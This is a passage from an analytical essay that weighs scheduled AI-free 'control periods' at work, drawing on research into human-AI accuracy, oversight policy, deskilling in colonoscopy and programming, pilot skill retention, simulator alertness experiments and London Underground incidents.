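| AI alone for four days, person alone on the fifth | 69.4% | 74.6% |
| Together for four days, person alone on the fifth | 66.2% | 88.2% |

For the hotel reviews, a split week, with AI working alone for four days and people alone for one, is about as accurate as having people work with the AI all week. Someone who accepts working together all week can't reject the split week on accuracy alone. The split week also gives people a day of unaided practice and frees them for other work on the remaining four. But its errors are less evenly spread, because accuracy drops to 55% on the fifth day. In the bird task, people and AI working together are the most accurate, and a day without AI reduces accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

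Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, and found the same overall pattern with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task. A control period also divides the work, but by day, so the person gets Wednesday's cases whether or not she is better at them. To limit the damage, an organisation could reserve Wednesdays for the cases that people handle best, though there will probably be fewer of these as AI improves.

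Defenders can fairly reply that these experiments compare performance over a short time. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates don't show how working with AI affects learning or the retention of skills. The results therefore measure the immediate loss in performance from a control period but not its later benefit.

### False reassurance and misplaced blame

Rules that put people in control can also make a bad system look acceptable. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, including laws, bills and official guidance. He found that most research suggests people can't reliably perform the oversight these policies expect of them. An agency can still present a flawed algorithm as safe because a person is involved. If something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame the employee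 who was supposed to catch it.

Control periods could be misused in the same way. A welfare office might answer complaints about a biased algorithm by saying that staff decide every claim themselves on Wednesdays. This would not help people whose claims are decided on other days. Green would require agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, provide evidence that any planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. A similar rule could require the welfare office to show what having staff decide claims on Wednesdays achieves.

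Green and Lobel both object to relying on a human in the loop by default, but they disagree about how good the algorithms are. Lobel says that tools such as COMPAS, which estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, reduce racial bias overall. Green says that algorithms have had high error rates in fields including criminal justice, and that many of the algorithms governments use are biased. If he is right about a particular tool, the agency should stop using it entirely, rather than only during periods of human control.

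Defenders can reply that a control period avoids one of the problems Green identified, because staff who decide a case without the algorithm don't have to spot its mistakes. The period might even expose those mistakes. If similar claims arrive every day and staff approve far more of them on Wednesdays, the office has a reason to investigate, though the difference alone wouldn't show whether the staff or the algorithm was right.

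People at the controls can take the blame for a system's failures, a role called a "moral crumple zone". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve stuck open in 1979 and cooling water drained away. The control room did not show the operators what was happening, and misleading readings led them to shut off backup pumps. Someone had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier. Much of the press coverage blamed operator error.

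The operators were in control, but they had inherited faults they couldn't see. A loan officer could face a smaller version of this problem if the AI entered the wrong income in a file on Tuesday and she relied on that figure on Wednesday. She might also be out of practice because her employer had given the AI most of her work.

In one respect, control periods are fairer than human-on-the-loop arrangements. *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, by Htin, discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber settled with the victim's family. Htin argues that the law required sustained attention that the driver couldn't reliably give. A loan officer who reads a file and decides for herself has much more control over the result.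 Htin would also hold an employer negligent if it put someone in charge without designing the job around human limits, and would require training in how the system fails.

The employer could still face legal trouble for the control period itself. Courts in negligence cases often use the Learned Hand formula, under which failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the severity of that harm. Suppose a radiologist misses a cancer on a day when the hospital has deliberately turned off its AI. Leaving it on would have saved work and reduced the risk, so the hospital would seem negligent unless the court also counted the future patients who might benefit from the radiologist's practice. A law that required the control period would give the hospital a stronger defence, but the patient would still have been harmed.

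### The cost of acting alone

A firm that adopts control periods while its rivals use AI all week bears the whole cost of the lost output. If s is 3 for everyone, a firm with AI-free Fridays pays about 15% more for labour per unit of output than its rivals. If s is 10, it pays about 22% more. Customers may see no benefit until an outage, and, as in Singh and colleagues' model, a rival can wait and hire the workers the firm paid to train.

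The firm might also find it harder to keep staff. In METR's survey, the typical respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive much of the value of their workers' AI use. But people who enjoy working with AI might want higher pay to go without it on Fridays, though others might prefer an employer that protects their skills.

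Competition is especially strong among AI developers. With s at 2.5, a developer that kept one day in five free of AI would lose 12% of its researchers' output. Research also depends on computing power, so progress would slow by less. Kwa takes a rough formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that weights human work at 0.55 and computing power at 0.45. It implies a slowdown of about 7%, equivalent to losing nearly four weeks a year. A company might be unwilling to accept that loss unless its rivals did the same.

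A national rule would stop domestic rivals from gaining this advantage, but the lost output would still mean higher prices or slower service for customers. The rule would also leave domestic firms exposed to foreign competition. This matters much more for software than for hospitals or courts, whose services people can't easily get from abroad. Countries could agree on a common rule, but each would have an incentive to let its own firms break it.

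Some firms might find control periods worthwhile without a rule. If several banks used the same AI provider and it went down, the bank whose officers could still process loans would win customers from the others. A hospital or government buying an essential service could pay extra for a supplier that had shown it could work without AI. One hour of human control in a 40-hour week reduces output by less than 2.5%, however good the AI is, so a firm that believed an hour was enough might accept that loss even if its rivals did not.

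## Whether people lose skills to AI, and whether practice keeps them

The skill argument for control periods assumes that people who routinely use AI get worse at working without it, and that a set amount of practice prevents this. If a bank had its loan officers work without AI on Wednesday mornings, this would protect nothing if they would be just as good after a year of using AI full-time. It would be far too little if they needed three days of practice a week to avoid getting much worse. Researchers have tested the first assumption several times but have hardly tested the second.

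### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. An adenoma is a growth that can turn into cancer, and the adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using an AI system to spot polyps in late 2021. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after.

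Before the AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards they found them in 145 of 648, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Detection fell at all four centres, and adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. The 19 doctors had almost 28 years of experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

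The centres were taking part in a trial in which the AI switched on or off automatically according to the date. Doctors did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period (47%) without AI, so they had something close to control periods, and much more unaided practice than one day a week would provide. If the AI caused the fall, that practice did not prevent it. The fall might have been larger with AI every day, but no group of doctors used it every day.

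The AI may not have been the cause. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled, so doctors may have been tired or rushed. Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways the adjustment missed. The study also lacks data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, so nobody can check whether doctors hurried.

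The colonoscopies done with AI in the later period add to this doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, still below the 28.4% they had found before they had AI. Either the doctors had become worse at searching, even with the AI on, or there were fewer adenomas to find. After adjustment, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Regression to the mean could explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest drop, 12.1 points. If that starting rate came from three unusually good months, it would probably have fallen anyway.

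*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two other measures did not fall significantly. This is persuasive for only one of them. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy fell by about 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is almost the same proportion as the detection rate. The study was just too small to rule out chance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of them.

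Even if the AI did cause the fall, it may have changed the doctors' habits or motivation rather than their skill. Osmani doubted that someone with 27 years of experience could lose skill in three months, and suggested that the doctors had changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors became less motivated and focused without the AI. A doctor who has got used to waiting for the system to mark a polyp might keep waiting when it is off. A reminder or a few cases might correct that habit, but regaining lost skill would need longer practice.

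In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested another interpretation, "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably finds polyps, doctors may pay less attention to finding them and more to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do next. This becomes dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills needed when the AI is absent or wrong. They therefore recommended scheduled "AI-off practice", in routine work or on a simulator, although they had no evidence that it works. In a published reply, Budzyń and two of his colleagues called their study hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

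### Colonoscopy studies that found no loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

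| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. This contradicts the Polish result less directly than it seems to, because Pedersen and colleagues tested doctors after taking the AI away, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once people stop using AI. Their final phase included about 170 colonoscopies per experienced doctor, so the average could have hidden an initial dip.

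The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may not have relied on it much, in which case their skills were at little risk. The less experienced doctors benefited from AI, but their final phase came an average of about 17 months after their first, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss of skill.

The result for experienced doctors is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the Polish one, to a rise of about 2.

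A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues lasted much longer. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, it followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Detection without AI did not decline, and it improved among doctors whose initial detection rate was at least 25%. The research team included developers of the AI system, which is a reason for some caution.

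*Reply to Henry and East* explains that doctors in the Japanese study did colonoscopies both with and without AI throughout. Supporters of control periods could therefore argue that regular unaided work kept the doctors' skills intact, but the result would be the same if AI did no harm. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that always used AI.

The letter they were answering, Henry and East's *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), raised a problem with using the adenoma detection rate as a measure. Doctors in the Japanese study found invasive cancer in 1.8% of patients examined without AI and 0.7% of those examined with it. Henry and East suggested that AI might distract doctors with trivial growths. The Japanese researchers replied that the numbers were small and that the cancers were too large for AI to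 make much difference to whether doctors saw them. They thought differences between the patients were a likelier explanation. If Henry and East are right, though, a doctor's adenoma detection rate could hold steady while she became worse at finding dangerous growths.

Outside colonoscopy, the workplace evidence consists largely of self-reports. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), radiation oncology staff reported that their manual planning and quality checking had become less sharp about six months after they began using AI. One physicist said he sometimes doubted himself even when he disagreed with the AI. These reports could reflect lost confidence as much as lost skill, and the two need different remedies.

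### Experiments that take the AI away

Randomised experiments can show more clearly whether AI caused a difference, but most last less than an hour. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

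The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17%, and they weren't significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had run into more errors and probably learned from fixing them themselves.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers let it write everything and averaged 39%. Seven asked it only about concepts and averaged 65%, although they took just two and a half minutes longer. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny. The programmers also chose their own approach, so the better learners may simply have asked better questions.

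This experiment studied people learning a new skill rather than losing an old one, so it is most relevant to junior staff. A control period can preserve only the skills people already have. A programmer who has always delegated her coding to AI may have few to preserve, and would need to spend her Fridays learning instead.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total for *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the second, 585 people, after exclusions, solved a few easy fraction problems and then worked through 11 more, either alone or with an AI assistant that knew the answers. Everyone then solved three problems without help. Those who had used AI got 71% of these right, and the others got 77%. An earlier version had found a gap of 17 points, but its method of excluding weak participants may have exaggerated the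 difference.

This was not skill decay, because adults do not forget fractions in 15 minutes. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems, which could account for the gap. Liu and colleagues also think instant answers make people less willing to struggle. In the first experiment, people who had used AI skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others, but in the second the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Participants' pay did not depend on correct answers, so they had less reason to persist than a loan officer or a doctor would.

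As with the programmers, the type of help seemed to matter. People who mostly asked for answers got 65% of the final problems right, while those who asked for hints or clarification got 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Again, people chose how to use the AI, but the groups had similar scores at the start.

Other experiments mostly fit this pattern:

- In a study of high-school mathematics by Bastani and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), unrestricted AI help during practice led to worse unaided results later. An AI tutor designed to guide students largely avoided this.
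- In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received feedback on how they were using an AI assistant scored close to a group without AI on an unaided test.
- In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, against 3.86 for people who had not asked. The slower solvers may have been the ones who asked for help.
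- In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, surgical trainees practised stitching a kidney wound while AI showed them the path an expert would take. They did better than a control group on six measures in a final test without guidance.

The surgical result shows that AI can teach a skill as well as replace it. It also suggests an alternative to control periods. A bank could have its system ask questions or point to the relevant page of a file, and give a recommendation only after the officer had made her own decision. She would then practise every day, but this would take up much of the time the bank bought the system to save.

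*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes a study in which people checked claims with AI over several weeks. Their accuracy improved while they had its help, but their accuracy on new claims immediately after using it declined from week to week. A study of this length is closer to how people use AI at work, though it is still much shorter than a career.

### What studies of pilots can show

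Pilots have worked with automation for decades, so they provide better evidence about whether practice maintains skill. Gan and Gan summarise three of the main studies. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) tested airline pilots in a simulator and found that their skill at flying by hand was related to how much they had flown recently. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach, in which a pilot follows a set path down to the runway. Recent practice was a better predictor of their performance than total flying experience or time since flight school.

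Casner and colleagues (2014) found that pilots who relied on automation retained their ability to control an aircraft better than the cognitive skills needed for manual flight. For example, a pilot might still hold the aircraft steady but be slower to work out what to do next. A control period should therefore include the thinking as well as the manual work. A loan officer who spent the period typing figures into a form while software interpreted them would not be practising how to assess a loan.

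The link between recent practice and skill is encouraging for supporters of control periods, but it does not show how much practice is enough. Suppose pilots at two airlines score as follows in a simulator test, depending on how many approaches they fly by hand each month. The numbers are invented.

| Approaches by hand each month | Score at airline A | Score at airline B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
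| 2 | 60 | 80 |
| 4 | 70 | 85 |
| 6 | 80 | 88 |
| 8 | 90 | 90 |

At both airlines, pilots who practice more have higher scores, so a researcher would find a strong correlation at either one. But if the pass mark were 80, pilots would need six approaches a month at airline A and only two at airline B. A correlation therefore isn't enough to set a minimum. An airline also needs to know what score pilots reach with each amount of practice, and what score counts as safe.

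Practice may not be the cause of the higher scores. Pilots who are good at flying by hand may enjoy it and switch off the autopilot more often. Pilots on short routes land more often than those on long ones, but the two groups may also differ in age, training and type of aircraft. Researchers can adjust for some of these differences but not all.

We can also learn little from airline pilots about people who hardly practise at all, because aviation rules require pilots to have done some recent takeoffs and landings. A pilot who had done none for a year would not be flying passengers, so she would not be in a sample of working pilots. But a programmer or loan officer who uses AI all the time could easily go that long without practising.

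### How fast skills fade and return

People lose cognitive and accuracy-based skills faster than physical ones when they don't use them, according to a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues, cited by Gan and Gan. A 2020 review of safety-critical professions by Vlasblom and colleagues found that retention depends on the initial training, later practice or refreshers, and the complexity of the task. AI mostly takes over cognitive work in which accuracy matters, such as judging loan applications, reading scans and checking code, so its users may lose skills faster than people who stop doing a physical task.

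Based on more than a century of memory research, Margondai and colleagues expect people to relearn lost skills quickly. This supports short periods of human control, because an hour of practice may restore far more skill than an hour of the original training provided. It also supports doing nothing until the AI fails, in jobs where people can take a few days to get back into practice.

A simple calculation shows why the rates matter. Let q be the share of skill that survives from one practice session to the next, and let r be the share of the missing skill that each session restores. If both stay constant, skill just before each session settles at

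qr / (1 − q(1 − r))

of its full level. For example, if a person loses 10% of her skill each week and a weekly session restores half of what is missing, then q is 0.9, r is 0.5 and she settles at 82%. The table applies the formula to some other hypothetical cases.

| Skill lost each week | Missing skill restored by a session | Level with weekly sessions | Level with a session every four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
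| 2% | 50% | 96% | 86% |
| 2% | 20% | 91% | 70% |
| 10% | 50% | 82% | 49% |
| 10% | 20% | 64% | 28% |

One session every four weeks might be enough if skills decay slowly and the sessions are effective, but if skills decay fast and the sessions are weak, even one a week leaves people at less than two-thirds of their full skill. An AI-free Friday could therefore be more than a programmer needs for one part of her job and too little for another. Real skills may not fade at a constant rate, and nobody seems to have measured q and r for the work that AI is now taking over.

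### The missing trial

No published study appears to have compared scheduled AI-free time with continuous AI use over several months. Gan and Gan, who reviewed much of this evidence, conclude that none of it isolates the effect of a change in practice on later unaided detection. They propose testing people repeatedly and following their work records. A randomised trial would answer the question more directly.

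Colonoscopy would be a good place to run such a trial. Clinics already record detection rates, and the Polish centres have shown that equipment can switch AI on and off by date. In their trial, however, every doctor worked some days with AI and some without. The new trial would randomly assign each doctor to one of four working patterns for a year.

| Group | Working pattern |
|---|---|
| Continuous AI | AI on for every colonoscopy |
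| Control period | AI off one day a week |
| Exercises | AI on for every colonoscopy, plus practice on recorded cases with known answers |
| No AI | AI off for every colonoscopy |

The group without AI, which the Polish study lacked, would show how detection changed for other reasons, such as a new mix of patients. The exercise group would practice on recorded cases for as many hours as the control-period group worked without AI, so the trial would also test whether practice has to be on live cases.

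Every doctor would do 50 colonoscopies without AI at the start and another 50 after a year. Doctors in the control-period group would begin their final test several days after their last AI-free day, because an outage could come at any point in the week. A randomly chosen fifth of each group would take an extra test after six months. If these doctors did better at the end than the rest of their group, the researchers would know that the extra test had provided useful practice.

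Detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, would take about 820 colonoscopies per group if every result were independent. Results from the same doctor tend to be similar, which could easily double that number. The trial would then need about 33 doctors in each group, or 132 in all, ten times as many as in the Norwegian study.

The AI would have to switch off automatically, because people may not follow a rule against using it. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% and about 25% of participants used AI when they were supposed to work without it. The clinics would also have to assign patients regardless of whether the AI was on, so that doctors could not save difficult cases for days when they had help.

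Several results would count against control periods. If doctors who always used AI did as well in the final test as those who never used it, a control period would have no loss of skill to prevent. If the constant users did worse, but doctors with an AI-free day did just as badly, one day a week would not be enough. If the exercise group kept its skill as well as the control-period group did, clinics would not need to turn the AI off for real patients to preserve skill. The best result for supporters would be that skill fell clearly with continuous AI, fell little or not at all with an AI-free day, and fell more with exercises alone than with the AI-free day.

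A non-significant difference should not by itself count as evidence that two groups did equally well. If the researchers decided in advance that a fall of less than 3 points was too small to matter, they would need about 3,500 colonoscopies per group to rule out a larger fall, or twice that if results from the same doctor were similar. A test on recorded colonoscopies with known polyps would be a cheaper addition, since every doctor could see the same cases.

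After the final test, all the doctors would work without AI for another month, and the researchers would track how quickly any differences disappeared. If the doctors who had always used AI caught up within 20 colonoscopies, they had probably changed their habits or needed only a brief refresher. A clinic that could postpone appointments for a few days during an outage would then have little need for control periods. If those doctors were still behind after a month, the case for regular practice would be much stronger, because few clinics could stop work for that long.

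## Whether taking over at intervals keeps people alert

A loan officer who knows how to recognise a forged payslip may still miss one because she has stopped looking. Attention can lapse within half an hour, whereas skill takes months to fade. One argument for requiring periods of human control is that people who sometimes do the work by hand will watch the machine more carefully when it resumes. Psychologists tested this in flight simulators in the 1990s, and their results support short, frequent takeovers much more strongly than weekly ones.

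### Ten minutes of manual control

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) reports the experiment closest to the proposal. Over three 30-minute sessions in a simulated cockpit, participants steered, managed the fuel, and monitored an automated system that dealt with engine malfunctions, all at the same time. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, and participants had to catch it themselves.

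In one group, everyone took over the engine task for 10 minutes in the middle of the second session, then gave it back to the system. In another, participants took over only if they had been catching too few of the system's failures. In the control group, the system kept the task throughout. All the groups caught few failures in the first 40 minutes. After the 10 minutes of manual work, both takeover groups caught significantly more failures than the control group.

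The percentages come from *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report edited by Morrison (1993) that gives an earlier account of what appears to be the same experiment. The 18 participants, none of them pilots, caught about 35% of failures before the takeover. Afterwards, the two groups with takeovers caught about 62%. In a related experiment, non-pilots caught over 75% of malfunctions when they did the engine task by hand. Ten minutes of manual work therefore seems to have reversed about two-thirds of the drop in detection under automation. Experienced pilots monitored the system better, catching about 55% with it on and 70% by hand, and a takeover helped them too.

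It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. According to another paper in Morrison's report, people who had taken over caught 60% of failures in the next 10 minutes, compared with roughly 30% for the control group, and the gap then narrowed. This doesn't fit well with an average of 62% over the whole remaining time, so the two papers may describe different versions of the experiment. According to the report's overview, a takeover restored detection to about its starting level, but detection then declined as fast as before.

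The experiment also doesn't show why the takeover worked. Doing the task by hand may have drawn people back into it. But they had also just seen several malfunctions, which may have reminded them to look for more, or they may have welcomed a change. A comparison group that rested for 10 minutes, or saw a list of the failures they had missed, would have helped separate these explanations. If a rest or a reminder works as well, a bank could keep its officers alert without switching off the AI.

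Some evidence supports the reminder. In another experiment in the Navy report, people caught more of the system's failures when its reliability varied than when it was consistently high or consistently low. The planted errors that Gan and Gan suggest as a test of skill might therefore also keep reviewers alert, especially if the bank planted many in some weeks and few in others.

The group that took over only when necessary benefited about as much as the group in which everyone took over, so a bank might be able to leave its attentive officers alone. But this result is little evidence about people who are already watching well, because most of the first group probably took over too. Participants had to do so if they had caught less than 57% of failures, and the average was only about 35%.

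### How often, and when

A later experiment in the same series gave people two takeovers, one after 40 minutes and another 20 minutes after the first had ended. People were better at detecting failures after the first takeover than before it, and the improvement lasted longer than with a single takeover. The researchers suggested setting the frequency of takeovers according to how many failures people must catch, since a higher target would require more takeovers.

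If a loan officer worked by hand for 10 minutes after every 20 minutes of automation, she would take over 16 times in eight hours and spend a third of her day without AI. She would lose about 6% of her output if AI multiplied it by 1.24, and 22% if AI multiplied it by 3, according to the formula given earlier. Working without AI only on Wednesday mornings would reduce her output much less, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it would make her more alert on Friday. The experiments followed people for little more than an hour after a takeover, and the benefit was already fading.

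Switching too often may do harm. In one of the Navy experiments, an autopilot took over the steering for two minutes at a time, between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes. According to a preliminary analysis, people performed worse the more switches there were. Their performance seemed to suffer less when they chose the moment themselves than when the computer did.

Other experiments found no such drawback. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Hilburn and colleagues, 1991), 24 non-pilots alternated between manual and automated work every 10 minutes and did no worse when they returned to manual control. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995), in *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, switched the steering between manual and automated every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. *Pilot Performance and Preference for Cycles of Automation in Adaptive Function Allocation*,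 which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that pilots steered less accurately as the cycles got longer, while their monitoring didn't change. In these results, the best interval depends on the task and on whether the researchers measured steering or monitoring.

The timing of takeovers matters as well as their frequency. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn studied 24 pilots for a chapter in Scerbo and Mouloua (1998), *Automation Technology and Human Performance*. The pilots flew a one-hour simulation in which steering was hard for the first and last 20 minutes and easy in between, much like take-off, cruise and landing. One group took over the engine task for 10 minutes during the easy phase and had help with steering during the hard phases. Another group did the reverse, taking over the engine task during the hard phases and getting help with steering during the easy one. A control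 group neither took over the engine task nor had help with steering.

The pilots who took over in the quiet phase caught more of the engine system's failures than the others, including in the last 20 minutes, when the system was back in charge. Those who took over at busy times did no better than the control group. But the quiet-phase group also had help with steering in those last 20 minutes, which left them more attention for the engines, so the takeover alone doesn't explain their better results. A bank should therefore avoid scheduling control periods for the hours when most applications arrive.

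### How much of the work to automate

In Kaber and Endsley's *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (2004), a computer helped people with a control task for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and they did it by hand for the rest. They also had to watch a gauge, and they did this better when the computer spent more time on the main task.

This apparent evidence against takeovers comes from performance on a separate job that nobody had automated, whereas the earlier experiments measured how well people caught failures in the automated task itself. Both results can be true, because relief from one job leaves more attention for another. If AI wrote a loan officer's routine letters, for example, she might read application files more carefully and still miss mistakes in the letters.

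*The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis on what seems to be the same experiment, with 30 participants, found that the share of time made little difference to how well people did the main task or understood the situation. How people and the computer divided the task mattered more. People performed best with a low level of automation. They understood the situation best with an intermediate level, although this didn't improve their performance.

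A bank might therefore benefit more from changing what its system does all week than from switching it off at intervals. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* reports another experiment with 30 people that supports this. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if it had been carrying out the task for them. An officer who always did part of each application herself might need scheduled takeovers less.

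The most recent summary of this research is Johnson's (2025) meta-analysis in *Teaming With Technology*. It covers 35 studies in which control shifted between people and automation. People did better on measures of safety, such as noticing critical events and recovering from failures, when control shifted than when it was fixed (g = 0.30, 95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). With a difference of that size, the average person with shifting control would do better than about 62% of people with fixed control.

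Many of the systems gave people more help when they were busy, which is the opposite of handing work back, so this result shouldn't be read as the effect of a control period. Johnson also grouped the studies by whether the person's state, an event, the person's performance or a mixture of these triggered a shift in control. No category was based on time. Shifts triggered by the person's state, such as a high workload, had the largest benefits. Those triggered by poor performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, partly because people could find them surprising or annoying. This favours designs closer to algorithmic resignation than to a fixed schedule, although a schedule does avoid surprising people.

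### The cost of a handover

*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013) calls alternating control a "problematic long-term strategy" because of the disruption each time a person takes control, gives it up or resumes it. The amount of disruption depends on how much she has to find out before she can act sensibly. Participants in the simulators always had the gauges in front of them, so they could start almost at once. Bainbridge's plant operators, however, came in a quarter to half an hour early to find out what the plant was doing.

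The table shows how much of each takeover is left for properly informed work, assuming the person needs a fixed time to catch up at the start.

| Length of takeover | If catching up takes 1 minute | If catching up takes 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 90% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 97% | 50% |
| 1 hour | 98% | 75% |
| 4 hours | Almost 100% | 94% |

Ten-minute takeovers suit jobs that people can pick up quickly. A loan officer who opens a new file has to read it from the beginning anyway, so taking over adds little work. A programmer who takes over a half-finished change from an AI agent must first work out what the agent has done and why. She would need longer periods of control, which could be less frequent, but her attention might lapse between them. She would spend less time catching up if she started a new task, but then she would learn less about what the agent had been doing.

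### Two incidents on the Jubilee line

Railways provide evidence from real shifts. On London's Jubilee line, trains drive themselves between stations. The train operator opens and closes the doors, checks the platform on video screens, starts the train and watches the track ahead.

*Train travelling with doors open on the Jubilee line* (2019), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, describes what happened to one of these operators. On 1 September 2018, after 33 minutes of routine running, some of his train's doors failed to open at Finchley Road station. He pressed the open and close buttons repeatedly. After 81 seconds he opened his cab door to look along the platform, and about two seconds later he broke a seal and turned a switch that bypassed the circuit meant to stop the train moving with its doors open. He had probably confused it with a different switch. The train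 then travelled to the next station with doors open at ten doorways, reaching 62 km/h. About 30 passengers were on board, and nobody was hurt.

The operator said he had "zoned out" and made "rushed decisions". RAIB concluded that the sudden jump from a low to a high workload had probably influenced him, but named fatigue and low blood sugar as alternative or additional causes. He had slept for around six hours and hadn't eaten for about 13 hours. The train also lacked an audible warning to alert him to the bypass.

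The train operator had shown signs of inattention before the fault. At 8 of the 16 previous stops, he had pressed the start buttons at about the moment the doors closed or less than a second later, which left no time to check the platform properly. RAIB had found the same habit in the operator of a Central line train that dragged a trapped passenger at Notting Hill Gate.

If the operator had driven part of the route by hand, he might have been more alert at those stops. Manual driving seems less likely to have helped him with the doors, because it gives no practice at diagnosing an unfamiliar fault while the train is running late. His annual training covered faults, but in a depot and without the time pressure. RAIB recommended better training for sudden increases in workload, and improvements to door controls, fault management and operators' awareness of sleep and eating, but it did not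 recommend periods of manual driving.

The other incident was fatal. RAIB's *Fatal accident at Stratford London Underground station* (2025) describes how a passenger stumbled off an empty platform on 26 December 2023 and lay on the track for around five minutes before a train arrived. The train's operator didn't see the passenger, "possibly" because automatic operation had reduced the operator's attention. A colleague standing on the platform may also have distracted the operator. Three more trains came in. The second operator saw nothing, the third saw something but didn't recognise it as a person, and the fourth recognised a person but didn't stop.

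RAIB concluded that repetitive work under automatic operation may lead to underload, in which people have so little to do that their capacity for attention shrinks. It recommended considering technology that detects people in danger and reviewing how underload affects operators. Greater alertness might have helped the first two operators, but the fourth had already noticed the danger.

Investigations like these start from an accident, so they can't show that operators who drive by hand would have noticed more. London Underground could look into this by comparing how often operators on its manual and automatic lines start a train too soon after the doors close. The Bakerloo and Piccadilly lines had no automatic operation when RAIB reported on the doors incident. Trains and stations differ between lines, but the comparison would be better evidence than a handful of accidents.

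Main-line railways in Europe are moving towards the same kind of automation. In *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis*, a report for the EU-funded Europe's Rail programme, Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues (2026) expect drivers to become supervisors who are more exposed to underload, boredom, fatigue and loss of skill. They based this on an analysis of drivers' tasks in Sweden and did not measure drivers' attention. In a Dutch simulation, measured workload rose for the traffic and network controllers because information from the automatic trains didn't match their existing software and procedures. So the same change could leave drivers with too little to do and controllers with too much. A schedule of manual driving would have to avoid the controllers' busiest times as well as the drivers'.

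### People who supervise AI agents

Nobody appears to have published an experiment measuring how many of an AI agent's errors human supervisors catch when they take back the work at intervals. The simulator results may still apply, since in both cases a person watches a system that is usually right. According to the overview in Morrison's report, takeovers seemed to help most with tasks that required people to interpret a changing situation, which fits supervising agents better than watching a dial.

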